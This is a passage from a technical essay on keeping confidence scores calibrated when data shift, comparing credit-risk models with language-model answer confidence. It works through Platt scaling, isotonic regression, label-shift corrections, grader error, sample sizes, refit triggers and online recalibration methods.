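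Llama-3.1-8B answered 82.4% of GSM8K problems and 35.0% of GSMHard problems correctly. The log-odds of these accuracies are 1.54 and −0.62, so b should fall by 2.16. It fell by 2.22, from 0.48 to −1.74. The table gives the same calculation for all five models. The predictions are calculated from the published figures, and Ma and colleagues do not report them.

| Model | Slope, GSM8K → GSMHard | Predicted fall in b | Actual fall in b |
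|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53 → 0.57 | 2.16 | 2.22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 → 0.79 | 2.29 | 2.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.054 → 0.065 | 1.37 | 1.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.39 → 0.52 | 1.68 | 2.92 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.18 → 0.11 | 1.86 | 1.88 |

Three of the five predictions are within 0.15 of the actual change. Qwen3-8B's is far off, and DeepSeek's is in between.

Llama-3.1-8B provides the best evidence for label shift because its scores changed along with its accuracy. Assuming the model was overconfident on both datasets, its average p(True) fell from about 92% on GSM8K to 68% on GSMHard. Label shift would produce such a fall, since GSMHard had more wrong answers and wrong answers tend to get lower scores.

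Qwen3-4B's close match is weaker evidence because its slope is near zero. The calibrator then gives most answers a similar probability, so b has to change with accuracy, whatever caused the change.

Qwen3-8B's mismatch may look worse than it is. The intercept, b, is the corrected log-odds at a p(True) of 50%, but this model's average p(True) was about 99% on both sets, so a small error in the slope can cause a large error in b. At a p(True) of 99%, the gap between prediction and fit is about half as large as at 50%.

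The published accuracies also come from the test problems, while Ma and colleagues fitted the parameters on other problems. Llama-3.2-3B may have been about seven points more accurate on the GSM8K problems used for fitting. That would raise its predicted fall to about 2.75, further from the actual 2.43.

Even with these errors, the correction would have helped. For a GSMHard answer with a p(True) of 99%, the uncorrected GSM8K calibrators would have given a probability 8 to 40 percentage points higher than calibrators fitted on GSMHard, depending on the model. After the base-rate correction, the difference would have been 3 to 11 points.

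The correction helps less when accuracy hardly changes. Under label shift, moving from GSM8K to the easier SVAMP should raise b for all five models, by 0.02 to 0.42, but b fell for three of them. It rose by the predicted amount only for DeepSeek, and Qwen3-4B's slope turned negative.

These tests assume the company knows the new accuracy. The EM algorithm of Saerens and colleagues estimates the new base rate without labels, but it needs scores that shift when the base rate does. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 15 points while its average p(True) stayed at about 99%, so the algorithm would probably have missed most of the fall.

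The algorithm suits classification tasks better, because their base rates are the shares of the classes. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) gives the example of a bank that uses a model to sort customer messages. After a service outage, complaints rise from one message in ten to four in ten. Under label shift, the odds that a message is a complaint become six times as high, so a probability of 50% becomes 86%.

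Iqbal and colleagues tested the algorithm on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options instead of writing text. Jev has no training data for the task from which to take the starting class shares, so they used its average predictions on unlabelled examples. They simulated 50 shifts in class shares for each of five datasets. The algorithm cut ECE by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and by 1.8 on hate speech, where Jev's ECE was 27.9 percentage points even without a shift. The effect was not statistically significant on the other three datasets.

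The simulation guaranteed label shift, so real changes would probably be harder to correct. Even under these favourable conditions, recalibrating on labelled examples reduced the error far more than correcting for label shift did.

### AUC matching

AUC matching relies on the AUC staying the same as on past cases, which was a reasonable assumption for the LendingClub loans.

How well a language model's confidence ranks its answers depends much more on the task. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, tested 14 open models on fixing bugs, fixing security vulnerabilities, and revising code to address a reviewer's comment. One of their confidence scores was the probability of the least likely token in the revision. They measured how well it ranked revisions that brought the code closer to a reference solution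 above those that did not. The rank correlation was 0.24 to 0.37 for bugs, but 0.08 to 0.31 for vulnerabilities. The lower success rate on vulnerabilities explains only a small part of this difference. For some models, a company that assumed the score ranked revisions equally well on both tasks would spread out the confidence scores for vulnerabilities too much.

To measure the AUC on the new task, the company would have to grade both right and wrong answers, and it could then use those graded answers to fit Platt scaling directly. Tasche also points out that the equations for AUC matching may have no solution, or more than one. With saturated scores, a solution may well not exist, because no slope can produce a high AUC when nearly every answer has the same score.

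Lenders also use AUC matching to avoid understating the capital they need, a reason that has no equivalent for confidence scores. The method might be more useful for forecasts of future events, whose outcomes, like those of loans, arrive late.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling needs graded answers, including enough wrong ones, and a score that differs between right and wrong answers. In code revision, average token probability often differs too little between the two, because most tokens involve no difficult decision. Lin and colleagues applied Platt scaling to this average on bug fixes. For 5 of the 14 models, every revision's corrected confidence fell in the same tenth of the probability scale, and for the other nine, the confidences covered only two or three tenths. When they used the probability of the least likely token instead, the corrected confidences covered five to nine tenths,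 and ECE was between 0.04 and 0.08.

The fitted slope shows this failure better than ECE does. DeepSeek's slope on GSM8K is 0.054, so raising p(True) from 50% to 99% raises the corrected confidence only from 61% to 67%.

Platt scaling's intercept gives it a large advantage over temperature scaling, which has no intercept, when accuracy stays the same. For CodeLlama-70B's bug fixes, 40.5% of which matched the reference exactly, the ECE was 0.04 with Platt scaling and 0.18 with temperature scaling.

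But the intercept also carries the old accuracy into new data. For the task of addressing reviewers' comments, Lin and colleagues fitted the calibrators on an older and noisier dataset than the test set. CodeLlama-70B's revisions matched the reference exactly in 51.8% of the test cases, but with average token probability, no corrected confidence exceeded about 24%. The ECE of 0.31 suggests that the calibrator gave nearly every revision a confidence of about 21%, which was probably the accuracy on the fitting data.

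Even with the better score, Platt scaling had an ECE of 0.21 on this task. Temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.09, although it was far worse on bug fixes. Temperature scaling always leaves 50% unchanged, so it cannot carry over an old base rate, and the true accuracy on this task happened to be close to 50%.

A company can detect this failure by comparing the average corrected confidence with the accuracy on a small graded sample. Much of the error in this case came from the change in the base rate. A new intercept might have removed that part, but Lin and colleagues did not test this.

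### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that answers with higher scores are right at least as often as answers with lower scores. When Lin and colleagues replaced Platt scaling with isotonic regression, ECE changed by at most 0.03. With 1,600 to 1,900 fitting examples per task, the choice between the two methods mattered much less than the choice of score.

A model update can break the assumption that answers with higher confidence are more likely to be right. Suppose that after an update, answers with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, while answers with 70% confidence are right 80% of the time. Isotonic regression can't give the higher score a lower probability, so it merges the two groups. If they are equal in size, both get 75%. The ECE is then zero, but the recalibrated probabilities no longer distinguish the two groups. The AUC rises only from 0.43 to 0.5, the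 value for random guessing.

Platt scaling could recover both probabilities in this example with a slope of about −0.40. But a negative slope means the model is less reliable when it is more confident. A company should look for the cause, or for a better score, before relying on such a correction.

In practice, confidence scores can fail to rank right answers above wrong ones. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.47 for p(True), so wrong answers tended to score slightly higher than right ones. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-4B had a slope of −0.30 on SVAMP. That could be chance, because the model got about 94% of the problems right, which would leave only about 40 errors among the 700 fitting problems. The ECE was 0.032 with either calibrator, so it did not indicate a problem.

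Tasche calls the assumption of an increasing map a strong one for lenders and says it "might be less often true than one would hope for". The assumption is harder to justify for a language model, because its confidence usually isn't trained on whether its answers were right. A company therefore needs to check the AUC after every update.

### Separate calibrators per segment

As with the programming and law questions earlier, a single calibrator can fail when the mix of prompts changes. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence on two types of prompt, but is right 95% of the time on the first and 60% on the second. If 80% of these answers are to the first type, the calibrator maps 90% to 88%. If that share falls to 40%, accuracy falls to 74%. Refitting the calibrator would correct the average, but its new estimate of 74% would be 21 percentage points too low for the first type and 14 points too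 high for the second.

Separate calibrators would give 95% and 60%, and both numbers would stay accurate no matter how the mix changed. Banks can calibrate loan segments separately because their records show each loan's segment and large segments contain many thousands of loans.

Prompts are harder to divide into groups because one prompt can be long, in French and about law. Fedorova and colleagues therefore aim for multicalibration, which requires the confidence to be calibrated within every chosen group, even when the groups overlap.

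The company may also not know which groups matter. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a method to search for them automatically. The method learns to place inputs with similar calibration errors close together, then estimates each input's error by averaging the difference between outcome and confidence over its neighbours.

The first test used artificial data with three groups, where the model's log-odds were 1 too high, correct and 1 too low. The overall reliability diagram looked almost perfect because the errors cancelled, but the method's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors. The next test covered 12 language models on four benchmarks. Some combinations of model and benchmark had much the same error everywhere, so a single calibrator is enough. Others had distinct regions of overconfidence and underconfidence,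 where correcting each region separately worked better than temperature scaling or isotonic regression.

Lin and colleagues tested the closest counterpart to calibrating by loan segment, which they call local Platt scaling. They used a language model to turn each prompt and its answer into a list of numbers representing their content, then used an algorithm to group similar examples and fitted a separate Platt calibrator to each group. A new example uses its group's calibrator. If it fits no group, it gets either the overall calibrator or no correction.

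The table compares this with a single Platt calibrator. The comparison uses the least likely token and counts a revision as correct if it brought the code closer to the reference. The ECE values are averages over the 14 models, calculated from the published results.

| Task | ECE, one calibrator | ECE, local calibrators | Models improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 0.059 | 0.039 | 12 of 14 |
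| Fixing vulnerabilities | 0.034 | 0.030 | 5 of 14 |
| Addressing reviewers' comments | 0.185 | 0.104 | 12 of 14 |

The gains were largest for reviewers' comments, where the test examples differed most from the fitting examples. DeepSeek-LLM-67B improved the most, from 0.24 to 0.08, while two models did not improve. When only exact matches counted as correct, one model got worse, from 0.06 to 0.10.

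These results are promising, but they don't show that local calibrators solve the problem of a changing mix of examples. CodeLlama-70B's results suggest that accuracy had also changed. Part of the gain may also have come from switching off a bad calibrator, because the best setting on this task usually left examples that fit no group uncorrected.

The gains are probably overstated too. Lin and colleagues considered 60 combinations of settings for each case and reported the one that did best on the test data. That alone could explain much of the small improvement on bugs and vulnerabilities.

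Lin and colleagues found that 20% to 40% of the test examples, or 180 to 360 graded revisions from the new data, were enough to choose good settings for reviewers' comments. A company with that many could simply fit a new Platt calibrator on them, but Lin and colleagues did not compare the two approaches.

Splitting the data also makes each correction less certain. In the example with two types of prompt, 100 graded answers would include only 20 of the second type. The standard error of the second type's accuracy would be 11 percentage points, compared with 3 points for the overall accuracy.

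Tests on language models that judge which of two responses is better show the same difficulty. In *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), two simple methods that calibrate within groups sometimes failed to beat a single calibrator, mostly on the two smallest datasets. A more complex method, which searches for the groups where the judge is miscalibrated, beat a single calibrator in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias.

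## Where do the labels come from, and when should one refit?

Fitting a calibrator with Platt scaling or isotonic regression requires cases with known outcomes, and so does checking whether it still works. Lenders learn outcomes late, and never learn them for applicants they refused. A company that runs a language model can have answers graded within days, but it pays for every grade, and some grades are wrong.

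### Refused loans and withheld answers

A lender has to wait a year to see whether a loan defaults, so its calibrator always reflects past conditions. On January 1, 2027, for example, the latest full year of loans with complete one-year outcomes is 2025, and those loans are 18 months old on average.

The data also leave out everyone the lender turned away. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that how much this matters depends on how the lender made its decisions. If the decisions used only information the model also has, accepted and refused applicants with the same features would default equally often. Statisticians then call the missing outcomes "missing at random". A model such as logistic regression needs no correction in this case, although it may have few risky applicants to learn from.

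The problem is harder when staff use information that the model lacks. Suppose the model gives 100 applicants a PD of 10%, and staff refuse 20 of them because of court judgments for debt. If 4 of the 80 accepted applicants default, a calibrator fitted on the accepted loans maps 10% to 5%. That is correct as long as staff keep refusing the same kind of people. But suppose 6 of the 20 refused applicants would have defaulted. If the lender automates its decisions and stops checking for judgments, the true default rate among accepted applicants with this PD becomes 10%.

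Reject inference estimates the missing outcomes of refused applicants. In a simple version, the old model scores these applicants and the lender treats those whose predicted risk is above a cut-off as defaulters, which passes the old model's errors on to the new one. In another version, the lender assumes that refused applicants default more often than accepted ones with similar scores, but it has to guess how much more often.

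Kozodoi and colleagues could test such methods properly because they had data on loans that a lender had approved at random. They found that reject inference could improve a model only modestly. Correcting the evaluation was more useful, because a test on accepted loans alone overstates how well a model performs. Their evaluation method repeatedly draws possible outcomes for the refused applicants from prior estimates of their risk, then calculates performance on accepted and refused applicants together. Using it to decide what share of applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%.

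Approving some loans at random gives the lender unbiased data, but it loses money on those that default. The equivalent is much cheaper for a language model, because a grader can check a random sample of the answers the system withheld for low confidence. Users can't report whether those answers were right, and the company never learns what would have happened if someone had relied on them. If it graded only the answers it shows, it could not discover that the withheld ones had become reliable.

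### How grader errors bias a calibrator

Many companies use a language model as the grader because people are slow and expensive. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues studied how well language models grade student science answers. The models' average accuracy was between 69% and 78%, depending on the dataset and model size. Keeping only the most confident grades did not help much. In 15 of 18 combinations of dataset, model size and confidence method, the models could grade fewer than 10% of the answers, on average, while keeping the error rate within 10%.

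A small example shows what such errors do to a calibrator. Suppose a grader passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the true accuracy at some score is p, then

share passed = 0.95·p + 0.20·(1 − p)

| True accuracy at a score | Share passed by the grader |
|---|---|
| 95% | 91% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 30% | 42.5% |

A calibrator fitted on these grades learns the right-hand column. If overall accuracy is 80%, the grader's errors cancel, so the average confidence is exactly right. But the best answers get too little confidence and the worst too much, and a test with the same grader would find no miscalibration.

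The company can reverse the formula if people check a sample of the grades to estimate the two rates:

true accuracy = (share passed − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20)

Researchers use the same correction, called adjusted classify and count, to estimate how common a class is from an imperfect classifier's predictions (Moreo, 2025, *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*).

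The correction fails if the grader's error rates depend on the kind of answer. Suppose the grader passes 40% of wrong answers that sound confident, but still 20% of wrong answers overall. If 80% of the confident answers are right, the grader passes 84% of them, and the correction raises the estimate to 85%, further from the truth.

In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) warn about this problem in a different field. Even a language model that labels 95% of texts correctly can bias a study's conclusions if its errors are related to what the study measures. They also found that the prompt's wording and the choice of model could change results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They recommend combining labels from several prompts, samples and models, which should reduce random variation but can't remove an error that all the models share.

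### How many labels are enough?

To estimate a rate p to within a margin m with 95% confidence, the usual approximation for the number of independent cases is

n = 1.96² · p·(1 − p) / m²

Estimating an accuracy of 80% to within 5 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.16/0.0025, or about 246 graded answers. Estimating a default rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,520 loans, of which only about 15 will default. An error of half a point could still mean setting aside 50% too much or too little for losses. Narrowing the margin to a tenth of a point would take about 38,000 loans.

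Grader errors increase the number of graded answers needed. The correction above divides by 0.75, which also divides the standard error by 0.75. A company would therefore need about 437 machine-graded answers to match the precision of 246 answers graded without error, even if it knew the grader's two error rates exactly.

These numbers are for a single average. Checking calibration requires an estimate for each range of scores, so ten bins with accuracies near 80% would need about 2,460 answers. A bin with an accuracy near 50% needs 385. If the company also wants to check five types of prompt separately, it has 50 groups and needs about 12,300 answers, which would cost $24,600 at $2 per grade. Even if the calibrator were perfect, two or three of the 50 estimates would differ from the true accuracy by more than their margins of error, just by chance.

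Random sampling requires the most grading for rare groups. If 5% of answers fall in a bin, the company has to grade about 4,920 random answers to get 246 from that bin. It can grade fewer by choosing more answers from rare groups, then weighting each group by its true share when it calculates the overall average. Lenders have less freedom because they can't create more loans in a rare grade without taking on more of that risk.

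The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. But cases from a short period share conditions, as the advertising tests with 6-hour and 12-hour windows showed, so 246 answers from one afternoon mainly reflect the conditions of that afternoon.

### What should trigger a refit?

A company could refit on fixed dates or wait for a sign that something has changed. Each trigger leaves a gap.

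| Trigger | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar date | Slow changes | Sudden changes, until the next date |
| A new model or prompt | The company's own changes | Silent updates by the provider, new kinds of questions, changed facts |
| An alarm on scores | Changes that move the scores | Answers that become wrong at the same confidence |
| An alarm on graded answers | Large falls in accuracy | Small changes, and changes too recent for the grades to show |
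| A fixed audit set | Changes in the model | Changes in what users ask |

Refitting on a fixed schedule is the simplest option and suits a lender whose outcomes arrive in yearly batches. But it also means refitting when nothing has changed, which can replace a good calibrator with a noisier one.

An alarm based on scores needs no labels, so it can run continuously. It can also go off needlessly, because some changes in the mix of cases are harmless.

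An alarm based on graded answers checks accuracy directly but has limited power. Suppose a company grades 100 random answers a week, its model's accuracy is 80%, and the alarm goes off when fewer than 72 are right. The company would get about one false alarm a year. If accuracy fell to 75%, the alarm would go off in only about one week in five, so the company would take about five weeks on average to detect the drop. An alarm on accuracy alone would also miss a change in which the model became more confident without becoming more accurate, so it is better to track the difference between confidence and correctness.

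An audit set is a fixed collection of questions with verified answers. The company runs it after every change of model or prompt, and on a schedule to catch silent updates. Using the same questions each time makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the set has 500 questions, and an update changes 50 answers from right to wrong or the reverse. The standard error of the change in accuracy is about (√50)/500, or 1.4 percentage points. With two separate random samples of 500 answers, it would be 2.5 points at an accuracy of 80%.

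The audit set has to stay out of training data, or the model's accuracy on it will be misleadingly high. Someone also has to update the reference answers when facts change. Even a well-kept set is a poor choice for fitting the calibrator, because its mix of questions may differ from what users ask. If the audit set reveals a change, the company should grade a sample of recent answers and refit the calibrator on those.

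### Updating after every outcome

Another approach is to update the calibrator a little after each outcome instead of waiting for a trigger. Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, do this with the two parameters of Platt scaling. For a case with log-odds z and corrected probability q, the method waits for the outcome y (1 or 0), then calculates the gradient of the log-loss and moves a and b a step in the opposite direction:

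g = (q − y) · (z, 1)

(a, b) ← (a, b) − (1/γ) · A⁻¹ · g

If an answer with a corrected confidence of 70% turns out to be wrong, q − y is 0.7, and the update mainly lowers later confidences. The matrix A accumulates the products of past gradients, so the steps tend to become smaller as evidence builds up. The constant γ, which Gupta and Ramdas set to 0.1, controls the overall step size.

The guarantee compares this method with the best single choice of a and b that an analyst could have made after seeing all the outcomes. Over T cases, the method's total log-loss exceeds that of the best fixed choice by at most

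2·(e^B + 10·B)·log T + 1

where B limits the size of the parameters: √(a² + b²) ≤ B. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one with drift. With B = 1.5, the bound is about 0.27 per case after 1,000 cases and 0.036 after 10,000. Always stating 50% costs 0.69 per case, so the guarantee means little at first. It also assumes that the original scores lie between 1% and 99%, which saturated language-model scores often do not.

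A method can do nearly as well as the best fixed Platt map and still be miscalibrated, because that map may be wrong. Gupta and Ramdas therefore add a second step that sorts the forecasts into bins and replaces each one with the average past outcome in its bin. If 85% of earlier cases with forecasts between 70% and 80% were positive, the next forecast in that bin becomes 85%. This version had the lowest calibration error in their main experiments. A third version chooses at random between nearby values and has a calibration guarantee that holds for any sequence of outcomes. With bins 0.1 wide, however, that guarantee limits the expected error to 0.10 only after 160,000 cases.

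On four public datasets with artificial drift, online Platt scaling did only slightly better than periodically refitting Platt scaling on all earlier cases. Periodic refitting did much worse in simulations with stronger drift. In one illustration, the original model's predictions eventually became the opposite of the truth, and online Platt scaling reversed them.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, applies the same idea to prediction sets. A prediction set is a range of values, or a list of possible answers, that should contain the truth with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. The method includes every candidate that fits the model's prediction well enough, judged by how far past outcomes fell from their predictions. It then adjusts how strict this rule is after each outcome:

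αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ·(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, αₜ is the miss rate the method is currently set to, and errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the truth and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next set wider. A hit raises it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when one set in ten misses.

Gibbs and Candès prove that, whatever the data, the average miss rate over T cases differs from α by at most

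(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γ·T)

If α₁ is also 0.1, the bound is 181/T, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 points after 10,000. A larger γ tightens the bound and speeds up adaptation, but makes set sizes less stable. In a test on daily stock volatility, sets built with a fixed rule failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive sets stayed close to 90% coverage.

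The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so a system could meet it with sets that are too narrow for law questions and too wide for programming questions. Gibbs and Candès also have a result about shorter periods, which at first required assumptions such as knowing the size of the shift. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes those assumptions. Neither version gives a confidence for a single answer, so the method can't replace a calibrator.

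Both update rules use each outcome before the next case arrives. If outcomes arrive d cases late, extending the proof for adaptive conformal inference to allow for the delay adds up to about d/(T − d) to the bound over T cases. A company that handles 1,000 answers a day and has all of them graded in two days is 2,000 cases behind, which adds about 2 percentage points over 100,000 answers. A lender that makes 1,000 loans a month and waits a year for each outcome is 12,000 loans behind, which adds 25 points over five years. Online Platt scaling would also adapt to the conditions of a year ago, so a lender gains little from updating after every loan.

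### Calibration without labels

Grading would be unnecessary if some other signal could stand in for correctness. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, use agreement between a model's own answers. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask the model each unlabelled question twice.
2. Record 1 if the second answer agrees with the first, and 0 if it does not.
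3. Fit isotonic regression from the first answer's confidence score to these ones and zeros.

A single comparison gives little information about one question, but the average over many questions with similar scores estimates the model's self-consistency, or how often it would repeat its answer. Once the calibrator is fitted, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

Zollo and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on maths and factual questions, with 400 unlabelled questions per dataset. Applied to token probabilities, the method cut the average ECE from 0.197 to 0.069. A second version, which first trains a small model to predict agreement from the language model's internal state, had a higher ECE of 0.083 but a better Brier score. With correctness labels, its ECE was 0.051.

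They also fitted the calibrators on one group of languages or one dataset and used them on another. The table shows the average ECE.

| Shift | Raw token probabilities | Agreement, token probabilities | Agreement, trained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between languages | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| Between maths datasets | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 |
| Between question-answering datasets | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 |

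The trained score helped under every kind of shift, though only slightly between maths datasets. The simpler version made calibration worse between maths datasets, and some calibrators fitted on correctness labels did the same between GSM8K and GSMHard. A company can often avoid this kind of transfer by collecting new pairs of answers on its current prompts, which takes computing time but no grading.

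The method's mathematical guarantee covers only calibration to self-consistency, meaning how often the model's answers agree with each other, and holds only when the new questions come from the same distribution as the old ones. The remaining error depends on how far agreement differs from accuracy. For instance, when facts change, a model that has not been updated keeps repeating its outdated answers, so agreement and calibrated confidence stay the same while accuracy falls.

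Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, try to reduce this weakness by adding a second model. They estimate an image classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data by comparing its predictions with a blend of its own predictions and those of a general image model. Their estimates were off by an average of 6.53 percentage points, slightly better than the next-best method's 6.72, but the error was 7.32 with a different general model. If accuracy were 80%, estimating it from a random sample of about 24 correctly graded answers would give an average error of 6.5 points.

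Moreo explains why calibrating without labels is as hard as estimating a base rate without them. If every probability is calibrated, their average is the base rate. Conversely, someone who could estimate the base rate of any group could estimate it for all the cases with a given score, which would give the calibrated probability for that score. Moreo proves that predicting a classifier's accuracy without labels is equivalent to both problems, so a perfect method for any of the three would solve the other two.

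No method can recalibrate without new labels under every kind of shift, because the same unlabelled data can be consistent with different outcomes. Moreo tested methods under covariate shift, simulated by mixing film and business reviews, and under label shift, simulated by changing the class shares in ten tabular datasets. For estimating base rates, the ranking of methods under one shift was almost the reverse of the ranking under the other. For calibration, versions of the EM algorithm of Saerens and colleagues were among the best under label shift but did poorly under covariate shift. Even methods designed for covariate shift did not beat Platt scaling fitted on the old labels.

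One method, which learns how changes in average confidence relate to changes in accuracy, ranked fairly high under both kinds of shift. But Moreo gave it different practice samples for each kind, so it may have benefited from being set up for the kind of shift it was tested on.

A few labels can often show which assumption is right. In the earlier lending example with 166 risky borrowers, the same scores implied a default rate of 1.3% under covariate shift and 15.5% under label shift. In a random sample of 50 loans, we would therefore expect about one default under covariate shift and about eight under label shift.
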